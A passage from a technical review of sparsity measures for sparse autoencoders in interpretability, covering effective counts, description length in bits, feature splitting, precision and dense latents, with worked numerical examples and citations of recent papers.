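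At width $D$, the Hoyer measure equals $(\sqrt{D} - \sqrt{N_2})/(\sqrt{D} - 1)$, so it ranks codes of the same width by sparsity in the same order as $N_2$. $N_2$ is easier to interpret because it is a number of latents. Neuroscientists divide $N_2$ by the number of entries to get the Treves–Rolls index, which they often compute over one neuron's responses to many images. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) reports this index and a thresholded count for models with 2 to 2,048 latents. Larger models had sparser codes on both measures.

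All Hill numbers treat any two latents as equally different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this among their shortcomings outside ecology. A code that splits its activation evenly between latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" scores 2, and so does one that splits it evenly between latents for "Monday" and Python code, though the first is easier to summarise.

### Small activations without a threshold

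He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, write $N_1$ as L0 multiplied by a discount:

$$N_1 = L_0 \cdot e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s \,\|\, u)}$$

Here $u$ gives every active latent the same share, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the actual shares are from that. For code Q the discount factor is about 0.26, which reduces the count from 5 to 1.29.

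$N_q$ needs no threshold because it is continuous for every order $q$ above 0. When an activation rises from zero to a tiny value, L0 jumps by one but $N_q$ barely changes. Adding 1,000 entries of 0.00001 to code Q raises L0 from 5 to 1,005 but $N_1$ only from 1.29 to 1.32. The researcher must still choose $q$, which sets how much small entries count. This choice can affect which code ranks as sparser, and the order of P and Q reverses at $q$ of about 0.11. Unlike $\epsilon$, $q$ has no units, so the researcher doesn't have to reset it for another layer or model.

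The discount works only if the small activations are small in total. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* proves that a tail of $m$ latents with a combined share $\delta$ increases the entropy by at most $\delta \ln m$ plus a term that vanishes as $\delta$ approaches zero. In the last code of the table, the small entries are each 1/80 of the largest, but together they hold 83% of the activation, so $N_1$ is 231. A ReLU dictionary with hundreds of weak false positives per token could still have a high effective count.

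The opposite failure occurs when one strong latent hides several weak but meaningful ones. Ten latents that each have an activation of 1 give an effective count of 10 at every order. If an eleventh latent fires at 40, L0 rises to 11, but $N_1$ falls to 2.6 and $N_2$ to 1.6. The ten weaker latents are as active as before, and someone who wants to know what the token represents still has to read them. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out tests showed that people can often recognise a latent even from its weakest activations, so the lower counts miss latents that people could interpret. Massive activations would make this worse, as they do for an energy-based cut-off.

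No single order of Hill number avoids both failures. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of the Hill numbers, warns against attaching too much importance to one number. Reporting L0 with $N_1$ or $N_2$ would at least show the gap between 11 and 2.6.

$N_1$ is awkward as a training penalty for a different reason, which is that changing one activation changes the total and therefore every latent's share. He et al. replace the entropy with an approximation that is a sum of one term per entry. They tested it on recovering sparse signals and removing noise from images, not on SAEs.

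### What the shares should measure

Raw activation size is the simplest basis for the shares, but it depends on the lengths of the decoder directions. If one of P's latents fires at 1 instead of 4 and its direction becomes four times as long, the reconstruction doesn't change, but $N_2$ drops from 4 to 3.4. Weighting each activation by the length of its direction, as for L1 and thresholded L0, brings $N_2$ back to 4.

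Another option is to use shares of energy, $a_i^2/\sum_j a_j^2$. Squaring makes small entries count for much less:

| Code | $N_1$, activation | $N_1$, energy | $N_2$, activation | $N_2$, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| One entry of 8, 400 of 0.1 | 231 | 1.8 | 34 | 1.1 |

For the long-tailed code, switching between activation shares and energy shares changes $N_1$ by a factor of 130, far more than the difference between $N_1$ and $N_2$ on activation shares. An effective count therefore means little unless its author states what the shares are. With energy shares, $N_2$ also no longer satisfies the Robin Hood criterion, because it is the reciprocal of kurtosis, which fails that criterion.

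*From Core to Detail* (2026) uses an energy-based $N_1$ to measure how many pixels each latent of an image model affects. It divides the count by the number of pixels, so a latent that affects $k$ of $D$ pixels equally scores $k/D$. A random direction scores 0.482 on average. Because the count ignores scale, it can be misleading for directions with very little signal. Among the directions from a principal component analysis, those that looked sparsest had almost no variance in the data. They carried no signal and could concentrate on any pixels, so the comparison leaves them out. An effective count computed from an SAE latent's activations across tokens can mislead in the same way if those activations never rise above 0.001.

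Activation and energy both describe a latent's part in the reconstruction. A researcher explaining the model's behaviour may care more about the latent's effect on the output, which can be quite different. Suppose the output is 80 times as sensitive to the directions of Q's four small entries as to the direction of its large one. All five latents then have the same effect, and the effective count is 5.

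### The uniformity of latent importance

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) applied this idea in their work on JumpReLU, which introduced the measure. They adapted it from a proposal by researchers at Anthropic to train SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations weighted by their effect. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, also used the measure.

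The calculation starts from the logit of the correct next token, which is the model's raw score for that token, minus the average logit. Call this quantity $\ell$. The estimated effect of latent $i$ is

$$y_i = f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x \ell\big)$$

The bracket is the rate at which $\ell$ changes as the activation vector moves along $d_i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how far the latent moves it. Dividing each $|y_i|$ by the sum of them all gives shares $p_i$. Let $k$ be the number of latents with a non-zero effect. The divergence of these shares from equal ones is

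$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{1/k} = \ln k - H(p)$$

and the uniformity is

$$r = e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \| u)} = \frac{e^{H(p)}}{k}$$

This is $N_1$ divided by L0, both computed on effects, and is the same discount factor as in the formula for $N_1$ above. It ranges from $1/k$, when one latent has nearly all the effect, to 1, when all latents have equal effects.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated $r$ over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens for JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries. The effects became more diffuse as L0 rose in all three, most strongly in TopK. Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern in the middle layers of Gemma 2. It was clearest in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and did not seem to depend on the size of the model or the width of the dictionary. If $r$ rises with L0, the effective count rises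 faster than L0, so at least some of the extra latents in a denser dictionary have an influence. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution against using this result to judge the quality of latents.

The numerator, $e^{H(p)}$, is a better candidate for measuring sparsity than uniformity, which is 1 whether two latents have equal effects or 200 do. But it relies on gradients, which describe only small changes and so may not accurately predict the effect of removing a latent. It also uses absolute values, so two latents that push the logit equally far in opposite directions count as two important latents, even though their effects cancel.

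### How many outputs a latent affects

Gao and colleagues also used an effective count in 2024, but they counted the outputs that one latent affects. They hypothesized that if a language model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect only a few possible next tokens.

They tested this on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They removed each active latent in turn at one token and recorded how the logits changed at that token and later ones, $T = 16$ positions in all. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this gives $V \cdot T$ differences per latent. They subtracted the median difference at each position, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. They then computed the participation ratio of the differences and divided it by $V \cdot T$.

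The result was 10–14% for latents, against 60% for individual channels of the residual stream. The expected value for random Gaussian numbers is $2/\pi$, or about 64%, so removing a channel has an effect almost as diffuse as random noise. A score of 10% is equivalent to changing 5,000 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 logits equally at each of the 16 positions, though Gao and colleagues describe the latents' effects as sparse in an absolute sense. Many of the actual changes may be tiny, since a long tail can raise $N_2$ considerably, as it did in the code with 400 small entries.

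Over most of the range tested, dictionaries with a smaller $k$, and so a lower L0, had latents with less sparse effects. One possible reason is that each latent has to represent more when only a few can be active per token. The trend reversed at $k = 512$, close to the model's 768 dimensions.

### Counting over a whole dataset

All these counts describe one token or one ablation at a time. Adding up each latent's activation over a dataset before computing the shares gives a pooled count, which measures how evenly activation is spread across the dictionary, not how sparse the codes are. Suppose 1,000 latents take turns, so that exactly one fires on each token and all are equally active overall. The effective count is 1 on every token but 1,000 for the dataset. If all 1,000 fire equally on every token, the count for the dataset is still 1,000.

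Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, use a pooled count for this purpose. Their codes have 1,024 bits, of which exactly 16 are on for every input. They calculate the entropy of the bits' shares of all firing and divide it by its maximum. Their three example codes have normalised entropies of 0.601, 0.899 and 0.998, which correspond to about 64, 510 and 1,010 effective bits. They consider a high value good because it means that no bits are wasted.

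Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a pooled count to measure superposition. They train an SAE on a layer with $N$ neurons, add up the activations $z_{i,t}$ of each latent over all samples $t$, and compute

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_t |z_{i,t}|}{\sum_j \sum_t |z_{j,t}|}, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

$F$ is the pooled $N_1$, which they call the number of effective features. They interpret it as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference. A $\psi$ above 1 then means the layer is in superposition. They rejected a count based on the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, arguing that it could not exceed the number of neurons.

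That alternative is also known as the participation ratio, which can cause confusion. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to compare game-playing networks in which all 64 neurons of a layer were active, and reports a ratio of about 11 in expert networks and 31 in those that had stopped improving. This ratio measures how many directions the activity varies in, whereas $N_2$ measures how activation is divided among latents.

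To validate $F$, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 known features into 5 neurons, and trained 40-latent SAEs on those models. The values of $\psi$ from the SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights. This is good evidence that the SAE preserves the ordering of the models, but weaker evidence that the count itself is right, because a measure that was always twice too high would have the same correlation.

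They also checked whether wider dictionaries produce higher counts. On a small network with 64 hidden neurons, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the layer, provided the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.01, $F$ kept growing, which they attribute to latents splitting into finer ones. With a coefficient of 10, almost nothing remained to count.

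They then applied the measure to several networks and describe the findings as exploratory:

- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut $F$ by up to 50%. They suggest that networks store each feature in several neurons as insurance and so have room for fewer.
- In small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, $F$ settled at 12 and 10. Compressing the models below that size destroyed their performance without producing superposition.
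- In a network learning addition modulo 53, $F$ dropped sharply when the network began to solve problems it had not seen.
- In the language model Pythia-70M, $F$ was highest in an early layer. There 21,000 latents were active at least once, but $F$ was far lower. The paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 for this layer, which has 512 neurons.

Their main experiment tested a prediction from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. If interference between features makes a network easy to fool with slightly altered inputs, training the network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that this training raised $F$ to as much as twice its original value in image classifiers with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in those with ten. Wider networks tended to gain effective features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a wide ResNet-18, a standard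 image classifier, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

### Objections to the effective feature count

All of these results depend on the SAE that supplies the latents. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ rises if the SAE splits one feature into several latents or learns latents with no role in the network, and falls if it merges or misses features. Different training runs can also give different values for the same network. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings and not reading $F$ as a literal number of features.

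Even with identical settings, $F$ could change when the features do not, if dropout or adversarial training changes the size of the activations. Halving a network's activations divides the squared error by four but the L1 norm only by two, so the same L1 coefficient becomes a stronger penalty.

Activation is also a less reliable measure of importance than the paper suggests. The paper's derivation makes each activation proportional to the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, divided by $\lambda$, but an L1 penalty shrinks strong and weak activations by the same amount, which reduces the weak latents' share of the total. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty removes code Q's small entries and lowers its $N_1$ from 1.29 to 1. An L1-trained SAE can therefore make a network appear to have fewer effective features than it does.

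Entropy does not guarantee that $F$ can be interpreted as a number of neurons. Shannon's theorem concerns the average number of bits needed to name one item drawn from a distribution, and a neuron is not such an item. If two latents always fire together in the same proportion and each has an average share, they add 2 to the count, even though a single neuron could carry both. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats latents as independent, and propose using joint firing to find latents that should count as one.

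## Description length in bits

Effective counts turn entropy into a number of latents, but Claude Shannon devised entropy to measure the length of messages. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to another person and measure the SAE by the number of bits the message takes.

For each token, the sender runs the encoder and transmits the code. The sender also transmits the decoder once, and the receiver uses it to turn each code back into an approximate activation vector. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only dictionaries whose error stays within a fixed tolerance and choose the one with the shortest description. The error can be the squared error or the damage to the language model's predictions. This method applies the minimum description length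 principle from statistics, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) calls a formalisation of Occam's razor.

Describing the decoder takes the same number of bits however many tokens are encoded, so the decoder adds fewer bits per token as the dataset grows. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume the dataset is large enough to ignore the decoder's bits, and count only the bits in the codes.

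### An upper bound and three ways to describe GPT-2

The simplest way to send a code is to list its active latents with their values. Since $b$ bits can distinguish $2^b$ things, naming one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If the sender rounds each value to one of $2^B$ levels, the value takes another $B$ bits. The whole code therefore needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. At a fixed width and precision this is proportional to L0, so the two measures rank dictionaries identically. They can disagree when the width changes, because doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent.

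Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 25,000 latents and a mean L0 of 65. They allow 7 bits per value, the usual 8 minus the sign bit. They compare this SAE with two extremes.

| Description | L0 | Width | Calculation | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 768 | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
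| One-hot dictionary | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 7 × 128 × 15.6 | 13,993 |

The sender doesn't need to label the raw activations, because it transmits all 768 numbers in a fixed order. The one-hot dictionary has a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The last figure is too high. Naming one of those latents takes 1,999 bits, and the bound adds 7 bits for the value, for a total of 2,006. The published figure comes from multiplying by 7 instead. When a reader asked about this in the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, the authors confirmed the multiplication and pointed out that 1,999 bits is still more than 1,405. But with the correction, the one-hot dictionary takes far fewer bits than the raw activations, rather than far more as published.

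The one-hot dictionary is the kind of lookup table that scores perfectly on a sparsity–reconstruction plot. Gao and colleagues call an infinitely wide one "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Its description length is infinite because $\log_2 D$ grows without limit.

For ordinary dictionaries, increasing the width adds few bits to the description length. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary doesn't increase the total description length if it removes at least three of the 65 active latents.

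### The cost of the dictionary

The bound excludes a lookup table only if the table has to cover every possible text. A dataset of a billion tokens has at most a billion different activation vectors. A dictionary with one latent for each vector would need 30 bits to identify the right latent, or 37 bits to encode its value as well, so it would score far better than the SAE, which needs 1,405.

This count omits the bits needed to send the dictionary. Each of its directions has 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each, and the sender uses each direction only once. The true total is therefore over 5,400 bits per token, slightly more than for the raw activations. The SAE's whole dictionary takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. Ignoring the dictionary is safe for an SAE of fixed width with enough data, but not for a dictionary that grows with the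 data. With only 100,000 tokens, even the SAE's dictionary would take almost as many bits as its codes.

Measuring the error on new text also exposes a lookup table, since its entries don't fit new activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend using the test error for small datasets. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) instead includes a term for the model in its training loss. The term sums the largest coefficient each dictionary element takes, so unused elements add nothing. It is only a proxy for the dictionary's description length and isn't measured in bits.

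### A finer cost from entropies

The bound overstates the length of a code, partly because a list of names has an order that carries no information. A better scheme uses probabilities. An outcome with probability $Q$ can have a codeword of about $-\log_2 Q$ bits, so common outcomes get short codewords and rare ones get long ones. The average length is then the entropy. Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropies of the latents:

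$$\text{DL} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{\alpha} p_{i,\alpha} \log_2 p_{i,\alpha}$$

Here $p_{i,\alpha}$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ has the rounded value $\alpha$, including zero. Each entropy splits into two parts:

$$H_i = h(p_i) + p_i\, H_i^{\text{active}}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first part is the number of bits needed to encode whether the latent fires, given its firing frequency $p_i$. The second is the number of bits needed to encode its value when it fires.

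If all 25,000 latents of the GPT-2 dictionary fired equally often, each would fire on 0.26% of tokens. Identifying which ones fired would then take 652 bits per token, compared with 950 in the bound. Adding 7 bits for the value of each active latent would bring the total to 1,107 bits instead of 1,405. Unequal firing frequencies reduce the total further.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

Wider dictionaries tend to replace one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting can reveal a useful distinction, but Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. L0 does not penalize this less useful kind of splitting.

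Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each, and both latents fire when both features are present. The other has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", of which at most one fires at a time. The reconstructions are identical. When both features are present, the three-latent dictionary uses one latent instead of two, so its L0 is lower by exactly the probability that both are present.

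Suppose each of two features is present on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both are present on 1%, and each occurs alone on 9%. The description length is $2h(0.1) = 0.938$ bits with two latents and $2h(0.09) + h(0.01) = 0.954$ bits with three. If both are present on 8% of tokens, each occurs alone on only 2%, and the description length with three latents falls to $2h(0.02) + h(0.08) = 0.685$ bits.

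| Both features present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting starts to save bits when both features are present on about 2.5% of tokens, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Below that, the two plain latents have a shorter description length, even though the split has a lower L0.

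The result depends on encoding each latent separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations (neither feature, A only, B only and both), so a sender who could exploit every dependence between latents would need the same number of bits with either one, 0.938 for the independent features and 0.680 for the correlated ones. Separate encoding adds 0.016 bits for the three-latent dictionary in the first row, because latents that never fire together are not independent. In the second row, it adds 0.258 bits for the two-latent dictionary, whose latents usually fire together. Compression alone therefore gives no reason to choose either dictionary, and the case for encoding latents separately has to come from interpretability.

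### Independent additivity

Ayonrinde and colleagues supply that case with a requirement they call independent additivity. The explanation of a code must be approximately the sum of the explanations of its active latents:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

When explanations are in words, adding them can mean putting the words together, as in "big, blue and bouncy". The requirement lets a person study one latent without controlling for all the others. With 25,000 latents there are over 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study. If each latent needs its own explanation, it makes sense to add up the description lengths.

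Without a requirement such as independent additivity, the shortest description would be useless. The text fully determines GPT-2's activations, so a sender could transmit the text at 15.6 bits per token or less, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could compute every activation exactly. GPT-2 would be the decoder, and its description length per token would approach zero with enough data. Independent additivity rules this out because the tokens do not make separate contributions to the activation vector. The decoder of an ordinary SAE adds one direction per active latent, so it meets the requirement as far as the vectors are concerned.

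The vectors of two latents add, but their meanings may not, because the pair can stand for something that neither latent does alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the activations and directions themselves as the explanation, and acknowledge that putting them into words is a further step. Transmitting a latent's activations can take the same number of bits whether the latent responds to Arabic script or to something nobody can interpret.

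The requirement also permits latents arranged in trees, where one latent can fire only if its parent does. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. An ordinary dictionary might have one latent for birds and one for other animals, which takes $2h(0.05) = 0.573$ bits and gives an L0 of 0.10. A tree would have a latent for animals and, below it, one for birds. The sender transmits the bird latent's state only when the animal latent fires, so the tree takes $h(0.1) + 0.1 \times h(0.5) = 0.569$ bits. The tree's code is never longer than the ordinary one, but here it is less than 1% shorter, while L0 rises by 50% to 0.15.

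Real latents depend on one another, so the sum of their entropies overstates the length of the shortest possible message. One response is to train latents to be less dependent. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder whose latents are either 0 or 1. The loss penalises the latents' summed entropy, and a second penalty on the covariance between latents brings this sum closer to the entropy of the whole code. This makes description length part of training, which Ayonrinde and colleagues had left to future work.

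To check the count, Cho and colleagues built datasets in which $r$ independent coin flips each switched one direction on or off, so the true entropy was $r$ bits. Their estimates matched $r$ at several widths but were clearly too high without the two penalties. On Llama 3.2-1B, the entropy of a layer's hidden states rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. They also report more interpretable latents than the SAEs they compared, and no dense latents. The covariance penalty acts only on pairs, so it can miss dependence among three latents when every pair is independent.

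### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested description length on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries of various widths and values of L0, all with a squared error of about 0.015 on test images, and calculated the sum of entropies for each. The dictionaries fell into three groups:

- Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had latents for small fragments of digits, or diffuse patterns like those from a principal component analysis. Their cost rose in proportion to L0, mostly because of the bits for the values.
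- Wide dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. They were costly because it takes more bits to say which of so many latents fired.
- The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes. Its latents looked like pen strokes, each of which could appear in several different digits.

Choosing by L0 alone would have favored latents that represent whole digits. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found a similar dip in an information measure at the correct number of features in synthetic data. The MNIST result extends this to real images, but it is one small case study, and the interpretability of the latents was judged only from a sample of pictures. The inputs were also pixels, so people could see at a glance whether a latent was a stroke or a fragment, which they can't do with the activations of a language model.

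Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that the number of dead latents began to increase at about the dictionary width where the description length started to rise, but they did not test this systematically. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a count of dead latents could indicate when a dictionary is too wide.

### Precision acts as a threshold

The number of bits per value, $B$, also determines which small activations are rounded to zero. For example, suppose code P has four entries of 4, and code Q has one entry of 8 and four of 0.1. Both use a dictionary of 16,384 latents, so identifying each latent takes 14 bits. The rounding levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 8.

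| Bits per value | Distance between levels | 0.1 becomes | Cost of P | Cost of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 84 | 105 |
| 6 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.258 | 0 | 76 | 19 |

At 7 bits, P has a shorter description than Q, and it also has a lower L0. At 5 bits, Q's description is shorter because its small entries round to zero, leaving only one name and one value. With perpendicular directions of length 1, rounding to 5 bits moves Q's reconstruction by 0.20 and P's by 0.26, so the loss of accuracy doesn't explain the reversal.

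Rounding thus has the same effect as thresholded L0 with $\epsilon$ set to half the distance between levels. That distance depends on the largest activation the levels must cover. If one latent somewhere in the data reached 32, the levels at 7 bits would be 0.25 apart, and Q's small entries would round to zero at that precision too.

Unlike $\epsilon$, the precision is chosen by its effect on the reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues lower it until the error grows noticeably. For MNIST they settled on about 5 bits per value, which changed the squared error by about 0.0001. This procedure discards small activations only if doing so adds little error, though the researcher still decides how much error is acceptable.

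A description length must count the precision of each number. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store a whole corpus in a single weight, if that weight had enough digits. An autoencoder with an unrestricted decoder could do the same with a single activation, for an L0 of 1.

Different latents may need different precisions. A reader of the forum version suggested using fewer bits for latents that only need to be on or off. The authors replied that entropy already accounts for this, since a latent with only two values needs at most one bit. But entropy also counts variation in a latent's values that has no effect on the language model.

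The binary latents of Quirke and colleagues are the extreme case, because they need bits only to identify which ones fire. In the GPT-2 example, that would save 455 of the 1,405 bits. At the same $k$, binary latents reconstruct less accurately than ordinary ones, but in three of the four layers tested, classifiers limited to a few latents detected concepts better with the binary ones. Because the experiment compared the two designs at the same $k$ rather than at the same reconstruction error, it doesn't show which has the shorter description.

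### Comparing at equal error

The GPT-2 figures have the same weakness. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact apart from rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair", but the effect is large. By a standard formula, a Gaussian number with variance $\sigma^2$ can in theory be sent with an average squared error of $\delta$ in

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}$$

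bits. If the error may be 7% of the variance, this is 1.92 bits per number, or 1,473 bits for all 768. Other distributions with the same total variance need no more than that. Most of the gap between 1,405 and 5,376 bits therefore comes from the SAE's lower accuracy and not from its sparsity.

This also matters for practical uses of the count. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to measure the size of messages between AI agents, with 12 bits to identify each latent out of 4,096. It acknowledges that it does not compare these messages with dense ones compressed to the same number of bits.

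*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent accounting, and avoids the problem by counting the bits needed to correct the reconstruction error. For each activation vector, it adds these to the bits needed to describe which latents fire, their values, and a share of the dictionary. The correction brings every dictionary to the same final accuracy, and takes more bits when the dictionary is less accurate. The formula above sets the number of bits for each value, so $B$ is no longer a free choice. A value that varies by less than the tolerated error gets almost no bits.

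Fel and colleagues chose the tolerance by degrading the activations of DINOv3, an image model, until the model performed worse on other tasks. Classification was almost unaffected with 20% of the variance missing, but depth estimation needed an error of about 10% or less. They then compared single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together. Specifying which 16 blocks of three directions are active out of 8,192 takes 164 bits, while specifying 48 separate directions out of 24,576 would take 497 bits.

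Across 288 trained dictionaries, blocks generally gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The best block size was two to four directions in the clearest case and one to three in another design. The minima were shallow, so Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks shorten descriptions than they are about any particular size. The single-direction baseline also allowed negative activations, which most SAEs don't. The result still shows that the choice of measure can affect the choice of design, because switching on a block of three directions adds three to L0, but the description only has to identify one block.

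The ranking of two dictionaries can depend on how much reconstruction error is tolerated. One may need fewer bits when a rough reconstruction is enough, and the other when the reconstruction must be accurate. In the discussion of its forum version, *Interpretability as Compression* predicts such reversals at a fixed precision but does not test for them rigorously.

Two dictionaries with equal error can also preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can match in both squared error and L0 and still differ in what a linear classifier can learn from them. Deshpande trained pairs of dictionaries on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, nearly equal error and an L0 of about 31. One dictionary in each pair had an extra loss term to protect such classifiers, which reduced the distortion of the classifiers' predictions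 by about 11%. The bound would give both dictionaries in a pair almost the same description length.

### Short descriptions with mixed latents

Even at equal error, the shortest description may use latents that combine several features. In the earlier example, two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens and occur together on 8%. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent. A latent for A alone has an L0 of 0.10 and misses B on 10% of tokens. A latent for the combination has an L0 of 0.08 and leaves an error only on the 4% of tokens where one feature occurs without the other. The combined latent also takes fewer bits, at 0.402 compared with 0.469.

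In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) develop this into a general argument. They use L0 as the length of the message and leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. If the best dictionary at a given L0 mixes features, any dictionary with one feature per latent needs a higher L0 to match its error. The increase depends on how often features occur together. The exact results assume perpendicular features that are either on or off, and a dictionary with too few latents to represent them all.

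Mencattini and colleagues then checked whether nine scores from SAEBench behave as a measure of mixing should. By their theory, a looser limit on L0 and error should allow purer latents. Among TopK dictionaries for a Gemma model, automated interpretability scores contradicted this in 89% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best score, which tests whether a few latents can detect a concept, contradicted it in 35%. They conclude that none of the scores clearly tracks mixing. But the theory describes the purest dictionary possible within each limit, and these dictionaries were not trained for purity, so they could violate the prediction even if the scores were accurate.

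## Latents that fire on many tokens

Neuroscientists distinguish population sparsity, where few neurons respond to any one stimulus, from lifetime sparsity, where each neuron responds to few stimuli. In a dictionary, L0 measures population sparsity on a token, and firing frequency measures a latent's lifetime sparsity. Mean L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so it does not show how much they vary from latent to latent.

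A toy dictionary with four latents and four tokens is enough to see the problem.

| Pattern | L0 on each token | Firing frequency of each latent | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent fires on every token | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| The latents take turns | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 |
| All four fire on the first token only | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 |

Mean L0 is 1 in every row. A latent that never switches off has the same L0 on every token as four latents that take turns, so even the full list of L0 values cannot separate those two patterns. One has to look at the firing frequencies. (The pattern in the last row has ideal lifetime sparsity but crowds all its activity onto one token, a matter of how L0 varies between tokens.)

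### Two dictionaries with a mean L0 of 50

Suppose a narrow dictionary has 100 latents that each fire on half of all tokens, and a wide one has 16,384 that each fire on 0.305% of tokens. If the latents fire independently, the entropy formula from the description length discussion gives the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active.

| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
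| Latents | 100 | 16,384 |
| Firing frequency of each | 50% | 0.305% |
| Mean L0 | 50 | 50 |
| Bits per token to name the active set | 100 | 490 |
| Bits per active latent | 2 | 9.8 |

The two dictionaries have the same L0, but the wide one's description length is almost five times the narrow one's. Sending the activation values at 7 bits each adds 350 bits to both totals and leaves their order unchanged. The difference in width doesn't explain the result, because padding the narrow dictionary with 16,284 dead latents would make the widths equal without changing its L0 or description length.

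Most readers would still reject the narrow dictionary. An explanation of one of its latents has to fit half of all text, and learning that the latent is active rules out only the other half. Learning that a latent in the wide dictionary is active narrows the possibilities to one token in 328. The bits counted against the wide dictionary therefore largely measure how much its active latents reveal. But readers might prefer the narrow dictionary if its 100 latents stood for plain yes-or-no properties, such as whether the token is a noun, because 100 short explanations would be far less work than 16,384.

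### How much of L0 dense latents supply

No published dictionary looks like the narrow one, but many contain some latents that behave like those in it. A latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens is usually called a dense latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense latents in JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries than in Gated ones, but the difference nearly vanished in the sparsest dictionaries. The difference also depends on the cut-off. When they counted latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, Gated dictionaries had about as many as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more when L0 was high.

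Even in the dictionaries with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of the 131,000 latents were dense. That allows for up to 78 dense latents, each of which adds at least 0.1 to mean L0. If 78 latents fired on 25% of tokens on average, they would add 19.5 to mean L0. L0 was below 100 in all these dictionaries, so the dense latents could account for a fifth of it or more.

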